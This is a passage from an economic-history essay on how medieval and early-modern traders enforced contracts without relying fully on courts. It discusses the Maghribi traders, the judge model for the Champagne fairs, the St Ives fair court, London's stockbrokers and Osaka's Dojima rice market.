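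His solution comes from a practice Greif had reported, in which members shunned a cheat only until he compensated his victim. Compensation gives the victim a reason to act. The agent will pay if the sum is less than he would lose by never working again, and if it is at least as much as he would gain by stealing, he has no reason to steal. Compensation also works better than permanent exclusion when merchants sometimes mistake bad luck for theft, because permanent exclusion would gradually use up the supply of agents with clean records.

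Edwards and Ogilvie also point out that a merchant who can collect compensation has a motive to accuse an honest agent. Harbord suggests that the rule allowing anyone to cheat an accused merchant may have deterred false accusations, since a merchant who made them could be accused in turn. His version also predicts that traders in a *suhba* would serve each other without pay. When every trader is both merchant and overseas agent, each can receive help with his own goods instead of a wage.

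### Reading the letters again

The model does not establish that the coalition existed. Edwards and Ogilvie counted five cases in Greif's work that might show punishment by the group and not just by the victim, and they examined the letters behind each one.

Edwards and Ogilvie printed a new translation of Abun's letter. Abun wrote that people answered his greetings by telling him he owed money. One said 100 dinars, another said 500, and the figure had since reached 1,000. Edwards and Ogilvie note that the letter doesn't identify the Maghribi whose money Abun had supposedly taken. The quarrel may have been about an inheritance. They place the rumours in Jerusalem, Alexandria and Fustat, all within 315 miles, and find only one man, the Fustat merchant Naharay ben Nissim, who had stopped writing to Abun. Within four years Abun was doing business with Naharay again. None of Abun's seven surviving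 letters mentions compensation.

Greif (2008), in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, replied that their translation left out 43 lines. In those lines Abun complains that Hayyim, who had done business with him before, should have waited to learn more before turning against him. He also complains that a merchant named Khalaf ben Salama had ignored letters from him and his brother-in-law. Letters that Gil published later show that Hayyim lived in Palermo, not in Alexandria as Gil had first thought. In Greif's own translation, Naharay kept silent because he feared "the public exposure of an answer", which suggests that other traders disapproved of anyone who wrote to Abun.

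Greif is more convincing on these points. At least three merchants had turned cold towards Abun, one of them probably in Sicily, and bilateral punishment cannot easily explain why Naharay would worry about being seen to answer. But Abun's letters provide no evidence for the compensation. The case also cannot show what gossip could do without courts, because the person who told Hayyim about the accusation had heard it in the court of the head of the Jewish academy, and Greif accepts that Abun's opponents may have approached a Muslim court as well.

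Traders also combined legal action with gossip, as in the case of Yahya ben Musa, a trader in Mahdiyya. After his father died, people accused him of various things, but the trouble began when a power of attorney against him arrived from Egypt. People who owed his father money then agreed to withhold it, until a Jewish judge intervened and stopped them. During the lawsuit, Yahya's opponent in Fustat threatened to ruin his reputation, telling the rabbinical court there that he had hoped not to have to "make known his doings to the communities of Israel in east and west".

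Another letter concerns a partnership between Khalluf ben Musa in Palermo and Yeshu'a ben Isma'il in Alexandria. Khalluf had sold his own pepper for a higher price than Yeshu'a's, and he put both sales into the partnership so that they shared the better price. In the same letter he asked to end the partnership. Greif infers that Khalluf was protecting his reputation with other traders, since he wanted no more business with Yeshu'a. Edwards and Ogilvie think he was trying to make a difficult separation easier. The letter is consistent with either motive. The partnership went on for several years and ended only when Khalluf sued.

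Much of this disagreement is about how much punishment a coalition requires. Edwards and Ogilvie look for news that reached every Maghribi and a boycott that all of them joined, and they find neither. Greif answers that the universal boycott belongs to the formal model, and that in practice other traders need only make cheating much more costly than the victim could alone. The theory supports him on this point. In the example of the trader who could gain 30 by cheating, a third of his future partners were enough to deter him.

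A looser definition of a coalition makes the Maghribis less remarkable. Edwards and Ogilvie observe that Macaulay's purchasing agents also gossiped about bad suppliers, yet nobody says they formed a coalition. Greif also argues that a successful threat of a boycott leaves little trace, because traders who fear it don't provoke it. He is right, but a successful threat of a lawsuit leaves little trace for the same reason.

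### Slow news and foreign partners

A boycott can work only if news of the offence arrives in time. Edwards and Ogilvie mention two brothers in Algeria who wrote to a third brother in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Traders could also dispute the news. Musa ben Hisda, an overseas agent, told his employer he was hurt that the employer had believed "such unjust words" about him.

Greif replies that their examples of slow news come from the edges of the trading area, and that a court deciding a case about a distant port would have needed the same news. He also points to an embargo the Maghribis quickly organised against Sicily, which Reason dates to around 1050 and attributes to a doubled tariff. Traders who could agree to stop shipping to Sicily could probably also have agreed to shun a trader. But the embargo was easier to agree on, because everybody knew the tariff, while Musa and his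 accusers disagreed about what he had done. Delayed punishment can also work. In the earlier example, total exclusion could begin ten periods late and still deter cheating, so if a period is a trading season, a year's delay does little harm.

Dealings with outsiders are harder for Greif to explain, because if only the coalition could keep an overseas agent honest, nobody would have entrusted goods to people outside it. Edwards and Ogilvie cite a Maghribi in Sicily who owned oil in partnership with local Muslims and Jews, and a merchant in Egypt who ran his flax business with what the historian Norman Stillman called "a whole army of Jewish and Muslim agents". Greif checked the documents behind Stillman's phrase and found three Muslims named, two of whom may not have been agents. Only two of the 97 traders in Naharay's letters were Muslims. In a separate collection of 105 legal documents on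 partnerships, three include a Muslim partner, and all three concern industry rather than overseas trade.

These figures suggest that Muslim partners were uncommon in long-distance trade. Greif now says his theory predicts less hiring of outsiders, not none. This is sensible, and the wages in the example support it, since a venture with a large enough surplus can pay for an outsider. But it is a weaker claim than his original definition, in which members hired only members.

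### How often the traders went to court

The Maghribis had courts. Muslim rulers let each religious group live under its own law, so a Maghribi went first to a Jewish court. If a debtor refused to pay, the court's officials could take him before the government. Traders also used Muslim judges, sometimes for the same transaction. The Jewish courts served all Jews, not just the traders, so Edwards and Ogilvie count them as public courts rather than private tribunals.

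Edwards and Ogilvie give many examples of traders who used these courts to appoint people to collect debts abroad, have deeds drawn up and complain about unpaid loans. One merchant in Qayrawan took letters from his dead partner in Fustat to court for certification and prepared three copies, to support his claim that the partner had owed him money. Edwards and Ogilvie conclude that business associations among Maghribis generally rested on legal contracts.

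Greif replies largely by counting documents. Gil's main collection contains 745, of which 29 are court papers. Thirteen of the court papers deal with the estates of dead traders, which had to go through a court. Only three concern disputes between merchants and overseas agents, or six if three uncertain cases are included. Greif therefore thinks that Edwards and Ogilvie mistook compulsory business, such as the certified letters of the dead partner, for a choice to enforce trade through the courts. He also corrects their use of Gil's statement that all *partnerships* rested on a deed from the court, which they had applied to all business associations, including the informal friendships.

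The three disputes make the courts look unattractive. In one, a merchant sued a partner who had been promising for ten years to pay him. In another, a trader's brother, who had been his overseas agent, borrowed money for a failing alchemy business. The Muslim authorities seized the trader's goods to cover the debt, and the brother then bribed them and took the goods himself. The third ended after several hearings, when community leaders proposed a compromise.

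Greif's evidence on informal friendships comes from a 2005 thesis by the historian Jessica Goldberg, who hand-coded a random 15 per cent of about 900 documents. Just over 1 per cent of the text dealt with legal action. Where she could identify the type of relationship behind a transaction, 75 per cent of the text was about informal friendships and 25 per cent about partnerships. Greif takes this to mean that about 75 per cent of agency relations had no legal contract.

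That step is doubtful. Goldberg measured the length of passages, and Greif says that counting the relationships is impractical. Greif sees no reason why traders would write more about one kind than the other, but partners may have had less to discuss by letter because a partnership deed already settled each man's share and the dates for rendering accounts.

Greif also reports that about 5 per cent of the letters refer to a dispute of some kind, which would be roughly 37 documents out of 745. Three to six court papers are a tiny share of all the documents but equal to 8 to 16 per cent of those 37. The comparison is rough, because several documents can concern one quarrel and many quarrels had nothing to do with overseas agents. It does suggest that traders who had already fallen out occasionally went to court. Court cases may also be underrepresented, because the storeroom belonged to a synagogue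 and a Muslim judge had little reason to send his records there.

So the counts make it hard to argue that courts were the Maghribis' main way of controlling overseas agents. They cannot show how much the threat of being sued made the traders behave well, for the same reason that the small number of lawsuits in Wisconsin could not show this. They also cannot be used to distinguish group punishment from the fear of losing a friend's business, since neither needs a contract.

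In about a third of the partnership contracts for long-distance trade, the merchant declared his partner as trustworthy as two valid witnesses. Under Jewish law, this gave up some of his right to challenge the partner in court. Greif thinks it usually gave up all of it, but the historian Phillip Ackerman-Lieberman, who collected the contracts, believes the partner's immunity was limited. Either way, a merchant who signed away even part of his right to sue must have expected something else to protect him. Greif suggests that these traders wanted a written contract mainly in case one of them died and the other had to deal with his heirs, who might not be traders. In the other two-thirds of the contracts, the merchant kept his right to sue.

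Some of Goldberg's coding fits Greif's model less well. She found that the traders wrote less about cheating by agents than about legal action, and far more about the risk of choosing a poor agent. In that model, all agents are equally able, and reputation matters because it deters theft. If the traders mostly used reputation to find people who could judge a market or sell at the right moment, then much of the gossip in their letters was not meant to deter theft. Khalluf's letter to Yeshu'a may be an example. He wrote that if he had listened to what people said, he would never have become Yeshu'a's partner, and Greif thinks the talk was about Yeshu'a's poor results, not his honesty.

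### A network without a clear edge

In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, a revised version of their paper, Edwards and Ogilvie move somewhat closer to Greif's view. They accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates who helped to enforce contracts informally, but still deny that this web was a coalition, because it was not exclusive and had no clear membership. They also say that the traders used it alongside the law, much as European merchants did.

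Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, starts from a similar picture but draws a different conclusion. Drawing on more than 200 letters, she describes the traders as a small-world network, in which people within each trading centre have many ties to one another and a few ties connect the centres. If Fustat and Palermo have 50 traders each, one letter can be enough for everyone in Fustat to hear about a theft in Palermo, provided its reader tells his neighbours. The news then has to make the slow journey between the cities only once, and spreads within Fustat by word of mouth.

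This lets Bernstein answer several of the objections. Such a network can support trade among many people over long distances, even without some of the conditions scholars usually think private ordering needs. It can also be what she calls "semi-closed", so a few Muslim partners would not destroy it. In an earlier paper, *Revisiting the Maghribi Traders (again)*, she argues that the facts Greif's critics raise do not refute his central point that reputation within the community did much to support trade. She and the critics now disagree mainly about the courts, which in her account the traders needed little or not at all.

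But if only a few people act as bridges, carrying news between two ports, a cheat on good terms with them may escape punishment, and an honest man they dislike may suffer. Musa ben Hisda could not travel to Egypt each time someone there spoke against him, so he had to hope his employer would believe his letter.

Bernstein claims only that private ordering "might have supported exchange" in this way. Letters in which traders in one port turned a man away because of a complaint from another would be stronger evidence than a network that could have carried the news. Abun's letter is the closest example, but it doesn't show how many of his partners turned him away or for how long.

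## Merchant courts and collective liability at medieval fairs

The Maghribi traders mostly dealt with people they or their correspondents knew. At the great fairs of medieval Europe, a merchant could buy from a stranger he would never meet again. The most important were the six fairs held each year across four towns in the county of Champagne, east of Paris. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, say these fairs gained European importance around 1180. Each fair lasted about six weeks, and traders mainly exchanged Flemish and French cloth for spices and luxuries that Italian and Provençal merchants brought north.

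Much of this trade depended on promises. Merchants often bought cloth on short-term credit, and a seller who had brought only samples might promise to deliver the rest later. By the time a buyer found that the cloth was poor, the seller might be back in Flanders. Bilateral punishment was no use against a stranger, and multilateral punishment required merchants from many countries to hear about a quarrel between two people most of them had never met.

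### A judge who keeps a record

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, proposed that a judge could solve this problem without any power to compel payment. They model the hardest case, in which two endless lines of traders move past each other and each trader meets a new partner every period. His conduct cannot affect his later partners even indirectly, so the contagion in Kandori's model never reaches him, and without records every trader cheats.

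Milgrom and colleagues then add a judge who also keeps records. Each deal goes through six steps:

1. Each trader can pay the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid award of damages against him.
2. The two trade, and each either deals honestly or cheats.
3. A trader who was cheated can pay to complain, but only if he made the enquiry in step 1.
4. The judge establishes what happened and awards damages if the complaint is true.
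5. The cheat pays or refuses to pay. Nobody can force him.
6. If he refuses, the judge records the unpaid award and reports it to anyone who asks about him later.

Suppose again that honest trade is worth 10 per period, cheating brings an extra 30 and the discount factor is 0.9. An enquiry costs 2 and a complaint costs 5. An honest trader then clears 8 per period, and his future trade is worth 72 today. Damages of 40 would keep him honest. They exceed the 30 he gains by cheating, so he would lose by cheating and then paying. They are less than 72, so if he did cheat, he would rather pay than lose his future trade. They also exceed the 5 it costs to complain, so his victim has a reason to do so.

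In general, with g, T and d as in the earlier condition for honest trade, let e be the cost of an enquiry, c the cost of a complaint and J the damages. If paying damages costs the cheat exactly what the victim receives, the system works when

T ≤ J ≤ (g − e) × d/(1 − d), and J ≥ c.

If damages were below 30, merchants would cheat and pay the damages. If they were above 72, a cheat would never come back to pay, and his victim would not spend 5 on a complaint that brought in nothing. The range narrows when wealth is hard to transfer. If a cheat has to give up 2 for every 1 his victim receives, perhaps because he must sell land in a hurry, he will pay an award of at most 36.

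Merchants might still prefer to save the 2 and let others do the checking, since each enquiry helps to deter cheating in general and most of that benefit goes to other people. The rule in step 3 discourages this because a trader who hasn't made an enquiry can't complain. Both partners know who has made one, so a trader who skips it to save 2 loses a deal worth 10, because his partner can cheat him at no risk.

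The rule about unpaid awards also gives merchants a selfish reason to turn away a known cheat. He has already lost his future trade and would not pay a second award, so he has no reason to deal honestly with anyone. A merchant who refuses him gives up nothing, unlike the bystander in the earlier example, who lost a deal worth 10 by joining a boycott.

The judge only has to tell one person one fact when that person needs it, so he needs no police and doesn't have to spread news across Europe. A cheat who has paid his damages is in good standing again. Because the threat of damages deters everybody in the model, nobody pays for a complaint, and the only running cost is the 2 for each enquiry. Milgrom and colleagues suggest that state courts eventually took over because they could save merchants this charge, since traders don't need to check every partner when a court can seize a debtor's property.

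The system can also survive much worse conditions than these. In one example, a cheat makes seven times the profit of an honest trader, an enquiry costs a third of the honest profit, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of the value is lost when a cheat pays damages. Traders still have reason to stay honest if the discount factor is at least 0.9.

### Bribes and rival markets

A judge whose records can ruin a merchant has the leverage to demand bribes, but an honest merchant does better to refuse. Suppose the judge threatens to record an unpaid award that doesn't exist. If the merchant pays the bribe, he expects the judge to return in every later period and take whatever his trade is worth. He would then have no future profits to protect, so he would do best to cheat his next partner, which would bring him 38 after the enquiry, less the bribe. If he refuses and stays away for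 one period, he keeps future trade worth 72. The judge then gets no bribe and loses his fee for the enquiry.

This argument depends on merchants expecting one bribe to lead to another, and it covers only extortion from merchants with clean records. Milgrom and colleagues found that bribes from merchants with something to hide are harder to prevent. A trader with an unpaid award could pay the judge to conceal it, cheat his next partner and again refuse to pay. In the example, he would gain 38 each time, leaving plenty to share with the judge.

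The model also has only one market, which the paper counts as a weakness. If a merchant banned from Champagne could earn 6 per period at another fair, the ban would cost him only 2 per period, or 18 in present value. He would then cheat for 30 and leave. The system therefore needs either a market that no rival can match or judges in different markets who share their records.

### When a town answers for its merchants

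Greif described a different arrangement, in which a merchant's home town answered for his debts. He was looking for the origins of impersonal exchange, which *The Birth of Impersonal Exchange* (Greif 2006) defines as trade that does not depend on expecting to meet the same partner again, knowing how he behaved in the past or being able to warn his future partners. Trade in the judge model does not meet this definition, because merchants check each other's records.

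*The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, a draft of part of Greif's book on institutions, explains what he calls the community responsibility system. Suppose a Florentine buys wool on credit in London and goes home without paying. The London court asks the court in Florence to make him pay. If the Florentine court refuses, the London court seizes the goods of any Florentines it can find and compensates the seller. Florence can then protect its merchants only by making the debtor pay or by giving up trade with London. If the debt is 100 and the trade is worth 1,000, Florence will make him pay.

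In Greif's account, judges in Florence treated creditors from London fairly because they favoured their own townspeople, who would otherwise lose their goods. Self-governing towns like Florence, called communes, were small enough for their members to know one another and had courts that could use force. A wool seller needed to know only which town a buyer came from, so towns had a reason to create ways for merchants to prove their identity. The system could deter even an old merchant on his last journey from cheating, because his town would go on trading after his death.

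In *The Empirical Method*, Greif traces the decline of collective liability to the growing size, number and diversity of merchant communities. Greif (1997) adds movement between towns and the difficulty of knowing who belonged where. Neighbours could vouch for a man in a small town, but it would have been easier for a swindler to pass as a citizen of a large one. A real citizen could also run up debts and then move away. Collective liability also treated merchants unequally, because a rich exporter with goods in London risked losing them over the debts of a pedlar he had never met.

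By the thirteenth century, various towns were trying to abolish collective liability and have states enforce contracts instead. Greif thinks the system may have undermined itself by encouraging the growth in trade and towns that made it unworkable. Individual liability gradually replaced it where rulers could provide suitable courts, although Greif says collective liability remained effective long after its formal abolition.

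### Embargoes against rulers

Merchants abroad also had to fear the local ruler, who could take their goods. In 1994 Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argued that merchant guilds helped protect them by organising embargoes. A ruler who robs one merchant may lose little if only that merchant stays away. He loses much more if everybody stays away, but he can then offer good terms to anyone who breaks the embargo. Such offers are less tempting to merchants whose guild can punish them for accepting. Guilds could also misuse this power. Greif says the Hanseatic League, an alliance of north German trading towns, later used its strength to keep out competitors.

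The Champagne fairs illustrate both the boycott and its limits. In 1262 Flemish merchants stayed away because the customs collector at Bapaume, through which the law required them to travel, had mistreated them. The king of France, who had annexed Champagne in 1285, did far more damage when he quarrelled with Flanders in 1297. His officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods, and the Flemings avoided the next five fairs. According to Edwards and Ogilvie, the tax yield of five of the six fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–99.

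The prospect of losing this income did not stop him. The Flemish town of Ypres alone lost an estimated 26,000 livres in 1297, about three times what the five fairs yielded in their best year. A king who needs money for a war may prefer a large sum now to taxes later, and an embargo does little to deter such a king.

### The courts at the Champagne fairs

Edwards and Ogilvie reject both the judge model and the community responsibility system as explanations for the fairs' success. The supposed private judges, the fair-wardens, were officials. The counts of Champagne began to appoint them by the 1170s, and the kings of France appointed them after 1285. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Merchants could appeal their decisions to higher courts, as a Genoese merchant did in 1306 when the wardens dismissed his claim against another Italian.

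The wardens also competed with other courts. Merchants could use the counts' ordinary courts and, in some of the fair towns, a mayor's court. The priory of St Ayoul in Provins had jurisdiction over the town for the first seven days of the autumn fair. Merchants liked its quick judgments and low fees so much that its court usually sat until midnight on the last day. Edwards and Ogilvie think this competition encouraged the courts to be impartial, since each wanted the merchants' business.

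Milgrom and colleagues had partly allowed for public authority. They wrote that a judge might be a local official, and that the fairs imprisoned merchants caught cheating. They also accepted that merchants in Champagne did not have to enquire about one another, arguing that the authorities controlled who entered the fair, so a merchant could presume that anyone he met there had paid any award against them. But they described merchants developing their own law "without the benefit of state enforcement of contracts". Edwards and Ogilvie are right to disagree, because a warden who could imprison merchants was a form of state enforcement.

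Edwards and Ogilvie dispute Greif's claim that the fair authorities gave up their legal rights over visiting merchants and left each group to its own consul. They find no consuls at the fairs before the mid-1240s, about sixty years after the fairs became important. Only Italian and Provençal groups are known to have appointed them, and a consul could settle disputes only within his own group. The Flemings, who supplied much of the cloth, never had consuls there.

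The fairs did use collective punishment, but Edwards and Ogilvie argue that it came late and was imposed by the public courts. If a debtor had gone home, the wardens could write to the authorities there and ask them to make him pay. After at least three letters, the wardens could threaten to ban everyone under those authorities from the fairs. Edwards and Ogilvie found only two mentions of such bans before 1260, and neither concerned an ordinary merchant's debt. The fairs had therefore flourished for about eighty years without relying on these bans.

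The bans were also slow and unreliable. London put the wardens off for seven years, and Florence once replied that it was too busy to deal with an unpaid debt. In 1264 merchants from Cahors attended the fairs despite a ban. Still, creditors paid the wardens to write these letters, so they must have had some hope of success.

In 1299 the wardens asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine who supposedly owed 1,600 livres to a merchant from Prato. The mayor heard the Florentine's side and decided that he owed nothing. The wardens then threatened to ban London merchants from the fairs, not Florentine ones. Edwards and Ogilvie conclude that a ban punished a court system, rather than the debtor's community, for failing to enforce a debt.

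This is a good argument against the view that groups of merchants policed their own members. It is a weaker argument against Greif's explanation of why a court would help a foreigner, because the wardens still put pressure on London's court by threatening Londoners who owed nothing. Greif's communes also had public courts that could use force. The dates are a bigger problem for him, at least in Champagne, because the wardens hardly used such threats before 1260, so the threats cannot explain the fairs' rise.

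### St Ives and the idea of a law merchant

The English fair at St Ives in Huntingdonshire left unusually full records. Sachs (2002), in *The ‘Law Merchant’ and the Fair Court of St. Ives*, studied its court rolls, fourteen of which survive from 1270 to 1324. The fair belonged to the abbot of Ramsey, and King Henry I had granted his abbey the right to hold it in 1110. The abbot or his representatives appointed the court's officers, who seized the goods of absent defendants and jailed others, and the fines went to his treasury. Merchants helped to decide cases, but unfree tenants did the same in ordinary manor courts.

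A case from 1293 shows how the court could go wrong. William of Abingdon sued William Martin for £11 on behalf of John of Abingdon, a London cloth merchant. Martin first objected that the plaintiff had no right to represent John. Two days later he produced a document in which John supposedly confirmed that Martin had paid. The plaintiff called it a forgery and asked for a jury, but Martin answered that nobody could challenge another man's deed. The court agreed and fined the plaintiff. Sachs is almost certain that Martin forged the document, because he would have shown a real one at the first hearing, and John was sixty miles away.

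The judge in the model never makes this sort of mistake. In the example, if a court upheld only half of all true complaints, the minimum damages needed to deter cheating would rise from 30 to 60. If it upheld only a third, the minimum would be 90, but a cheat would leave for good rather than pay more than 72, the value of his future trade.

Sachs was also testing a broader claim about the "law merchant". Benson (2010) uses the term for customary law that merchants made, adjudicated and enforced privately, and that governed nearly all trade in Europe and the Middle East by the end of the eleventh century. Milgrom and colleagues drew on Benson's earlier work for their history. But Sachs found that at St Ives the phrase meant a mixture of local custom and ideas about fair dealing. He reports in *From St. Ives to Cyberspace* (2005) that commercial customs varied significantly between towns and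 fairs.

In *The Medieval Law Merchant*, the legal historian Kadens argues more broadly that merchants neither had a uniform customary law nor needed one, and that the most widespread parts of commercial law came from contracts and statutes. She complains that historians have warned against the law merchant story for decades with little effect. Edwards and Ogilvie add that in medieval documents, "law merchant" usually refers to rules of procedure, such as how to get a quick hearing and what counts as proof.

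Benson's claim depends on a uniform law, but the judge model only requires merchants at a single fair to agree on what counts as cheating there. The lack of common rules would matter more if judges at different fairs tried to enforce one another's awards, since a sale that was fraudulent in Troyes might be acceptable in St Ives.

### What survives of the model

Edwards and Ogilvie criticise Milgrom and colleagues' model, but their own explanation of the fairs before 1260 supports part of it. A debtor could then escape the Champagne courts by going home. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that he usually paid because he would otherwise have had to avoid the fairs permanently, and no other market offered him as much. Milgrom and colleagues use the same reasoning to set the upper limit on damages, since a merchant in their model pays only if the award is less than his future trade is worth.

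Future trade therefore still mattered even when a court could use force. Wardens could imprison a merchant who was at the fair, but once he had left they depended largely on his wish to return. The court at St Ives also seems to have combined force and reputation. Sachs (2012), in *Conflict Resolution at a Medieval English Fair*, argues that it attracted merchants because it could both damage a cheat's reputation and use the coercion needed to govern a mixed crowd of traders. It also relied on what the community knew instead of sending officials to gather facts.

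The history has no example of the whole model at work, and the model is presented as a stylisation that belongs to no particular place or date. It proves that a judge with no power to enforce rulings could keep strangers honest under certain conditions, but the judges in Champagne and St Ives had that power, and the merchants who traded there knew it.

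## London stockbrokers and Osaka rice traders in the eighteenth century

The wardens in Champagne could imprison a merchant who failed to pay. London's stockbrokers also had courts nearby in the eighteenth century, but Parliament had banned much of their business, and a broker who sued over a banned deal could not expect the courts to enforce it. The Japanese government refused to enforce the contracts of Osaka's rice traders, except during twelve years when it let them sue.

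Both markets relied on forward contracts, in which two people fix a price now and leave delivery and payment until later. Suppose a broker agrees in January to buy a share in April for £100. If the share is worth only £70 in April, keeping his word costs him £30. His temptation to default depends on how far the price moves, which nobody knows when the deal is made. In the earlier example, a trader lost 90 if everyone refused to deal with him for ever, so he would pay a loss of 30 but not one of 120. Reputation may therefore keep brokers honest in quiet months but fail in a crash, when some of them will also owe more than they own and be unable to pay.

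### From the Royal Exchange to the coffee houses

Stringham (2002), in *The Emergence of the London Stock Exchange as a Self-Policing Club*, describes how London's brokers left the Royal Exchange, where they had first traded among grocers, druggists and clothiers. At the end of the seventeenth century, the number of joint-stock companies, whose owners hold transferable shares, rose from 15 to 150 in six years. The growing crowd of stockbrokers was not entirely welcome, and an act of 1696 set out to license them and limit their number. Most avoided the act by leaving the Royal Exchange in 1698. In 1700 the City stopped them from gathering in the streets, so they traded in the coffee houses of Exchange Alley, especially Jonathan's.

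Brokers commonly settled their bargains once a quarter, and a lot could go wrong in the meantime. Thomas Mortimer, who wrote a guide to the market, warned that often neither a broker nor his customer had any money.

Barnard's Act of 1734, named after the MP Sir John Barnard, was meant to stop what it called "the infamous Practice of Stock-jobbing". According to *The Past and Future of Exchanges as Regulators* (Stringham, 2016), the Act banned forward contracts, trading on margin (with partly borrowed money) and options, which give their holder the right to buy or sell at a fixed price. According to lecture notes dated 1766, Adam Smith told his students that "the law gives no redress" if a seller failed to deliver stock he had sold for a later date. Smith traced the policy to the South Sea scheme, whose shares had collapsed in 1720.

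Many officials especially disliked deals that the parties settled by paying "differences". A broker who had agreed to pay £100 for a share now worth £70 could buy it as agreed, or he could pay the seller £30 and let him keep it. The broker lost £30 either way, but officials regarded the purchase as a genuine sale and the £30 payment as settling a bet.

London's brokers kept trading shares forward despite the ban. Adam Smith compared them to gamblers, who paid even large debts that no court would enforce, since nobody would play with them again if they didn't. He also thought that frequent dealing made people honest, since a man who makes 20 contracts in a day would lose more by looking like a cheat than he could gain by cheating. Stringham notes that Amsterdam's brokers had traded shares forward under similar bans in the previous century.

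### Lame ducks

Brokers called a man who defaulted a "lame duck" and banished him from Jonathan's. Mortimer wrote in 1761 that there were lame ducks at almost every quarterly settlement, so the punishment didn't deter everyone. He also wrote that a lame duck could still act as a broker "at the offices", probably those where companies registered share transfers, so banishment took away only part of his trade. If a broker kept half of his trade in the earlier example, he would lose 45 instead of 90, and a loss of 60 on a falling share would tempt him to default.

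Defaulters also returned to the coffee house and found people who didn't know they had defaulted, so the brokers wrote defaulters' names on a blackboard. This spread news far more easily than the Maghribi traders' letters, because anyone who came in to trade could read it. But each broker still had to decide whether to turn down a listed man's business, and brokers could not use the board to identify a newcomer who had no money but had not yet defaulted.

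In 1762, 150 brokers rented Jonathan's coffee house for their exclusive use, each paying £8 a year, or £1,200 in all. A broker they had ejected sued, and the court decided that the coffee house had no right to exclude outsiders. In 1772 a letter writer complained in a magazine that the brokers at Jonathan's still admitted "none but their own fraternity", so they may have largely ignored the ruling.

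The following year brokers bought a building, which they called New Jonathan's and soon renamed the Stock Exchange. Anyone could enter by paying a daily fee, which was too low to keep out unreliable brokers. The owners therefore closed the house in February 1801 and reopened it in March as a subscription room. Members paid ten guineas (£10.50) a year, and committees voted on each applicant. A committee could also fine members for disorderly conduct. The fines went to charity, so the committee had no financial reason to impose them unfairly.

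This arrangement lasted only a few months. Many of the regulars disliked the changes, and one member refused to pay his fine because he didn't accept that the new rules applied to him. The brokers who wanted stricter rules then left to found another exchange. They raised the money by issuing 400 shares, with a limit of four per person, and put up a building at Capel Court. Brokers from the old exchange could apply to join, but now they had to accept the rules first.

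### What the closed door added

An exchange with members can punish defaulters by expelling them, so it does not have to rely on individual brokers to shun them. In the coffee house, a broker who refused to deal with a defaulter gave up a commission, and he might have preferred to leave the refusing to others. Once the exchange expelled a member, nobody could trade with him there, even if they wanted to. Members also voted on applicants, which made it harder for an expelled man to return and let them reject anyone who seemed likely to default. The exchange fined members for offences too small to justify expulsion.

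A group that can exclude cheats can also exclude competitors. In 1810 some brokers who had been excluded from the exchange asked Parliament for an open public market. One member replied that the real purpose of their bill was "to shelter convicted defaulters". The exchange remained closed to non-members. Both sides were obviously arguing in their own interest.

Stringham answers the charge that the exchange was a cartel with an argument by the legal scholar Paul Mahoney. If an exchange overcharges and investors can trade elsewhere, they will, and only the exchange's members will suffer. But rival markets also weaken the threat of expulsion, as they did for Milgrom and colleagues' judge. Mahoney's argument and the threat can both hold only if rival markets accept honest investors but keep out disgraced brokers, which requires their members to learn who has been expelled.

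### Whether the courts were closed

Stringham concludes that the world's first stock markets all relied on private rules for hundreds of years, and that governments did not enforce many of their contracts. He wants modern investors to have the same freedom to choose between competing private regulators. His history depends partly on courts having refused to enforce such contracts.

Tait's *Speculation and the English Common Law Courts, 1697-1845* finds that few disputes about stock dealing reached the common-law courts in those years. When they did, the judges mostly avoided enforcing the regulations and upheld the private contracts. Many of these judges were active traders and investors, and Tait regards them as an integral part of the exchange's own system of regulation.

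So Smith may have described the statute better than the courts. A broker who defaulted on a banned contract could not be sure that a judge would let him off, and this uncertainty may have made some brokers pay. That weakens the claim that the market worked without law more than it weakens the claim that brokers could manage without courts they could rely on. Someone who believed what Smith told his students would have expected no redress, yet brokers went on making these deals. The number of cases can't settle the matter, for the same reason that it couldn't in Wisconsin. Rulings that upheld ordinary sales of stock don't affect Stringham's argument, which concerns the deals that Parliament had banned.

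Courts had a more obvious effect on who could enter the market. The 1762 ruling on Jonathan's denied the brokers a closed market, and they didn't securely have one until they moved to Capel Court some forty years later. Even then, their most important punishment depended on owning a building, and the owners could presumably use the law to remove a trespasser, as any householder could.

### Rice that nobody delivered

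The Dojima rice market in Osaka is the closest thing to a natural experiment on private ordering, because the government opened the courts to its traders and later closed them again. *Private Ordering at the World's First Futures Exchange* (West, 2000) reports that trade flourished there from the late seventeenth century until shortly before the Second World War.

Feudal lords collected taxes in rice and shipped what they didn't need to warehouses in Osaka. Merchants traded bills issued by the warehouses instead of moving the rice (Schaede 1989, *Forwards and Futures in Tokugawa-Period Japan*). From about 1700 the standard bill was for 10 koku (1,800 litres) of rice. The warehouses issued more bills than they could cover. In 1749 the bills in circulation represented more than 110,000 bales, while the warehouses held about 30,000.

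Holders of Osaka rice bills depended on the promises of the domain lords who issued them. When a fire destroyed the warehouses of two domains, Murakami and Kaga, Murakami honoured all its bills to protect its reputation. Kaga's rulers at first refused to cover losses from fire, but they gave way after the holders protested.

Futures traders did not need bills either. A futures contract is a standardised forward contract that people can trade on an exchange. At Dojima it usually covered 100 koku of a standard grade of rice, and traders entered each deal in a book. They had to close their positions by the end of each trading period, usually by paying or receiving the change in price. The year had three periods, with a break of about ten days between them so that nobody could carry a position over.

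The shogunate, Japan's military government, long treated trading in rice futures as gambling. Moss and Kintgen (2009), in *The Dojima Rice Market and the Origins of Futures Trading*, attribute its change of policy to the falling price of rice. Rice provided 90 per cent of the shogunate's revenue, and many samurai were paid in rice or at a price linked to it. By 1729 the price had fallen to about 40 per cent of its 1721 level. The shogun, Tokugawa Yoshimune, authorised the futures market in 1730, hoping it would raise the price. But the market's contracts remained unenforceable in court. West stresses that the government forced these traders out of the legal system, whereas traders in many other studies of private ordering had chosen to stay out of it.

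### Deposits, notebooks and blacklists

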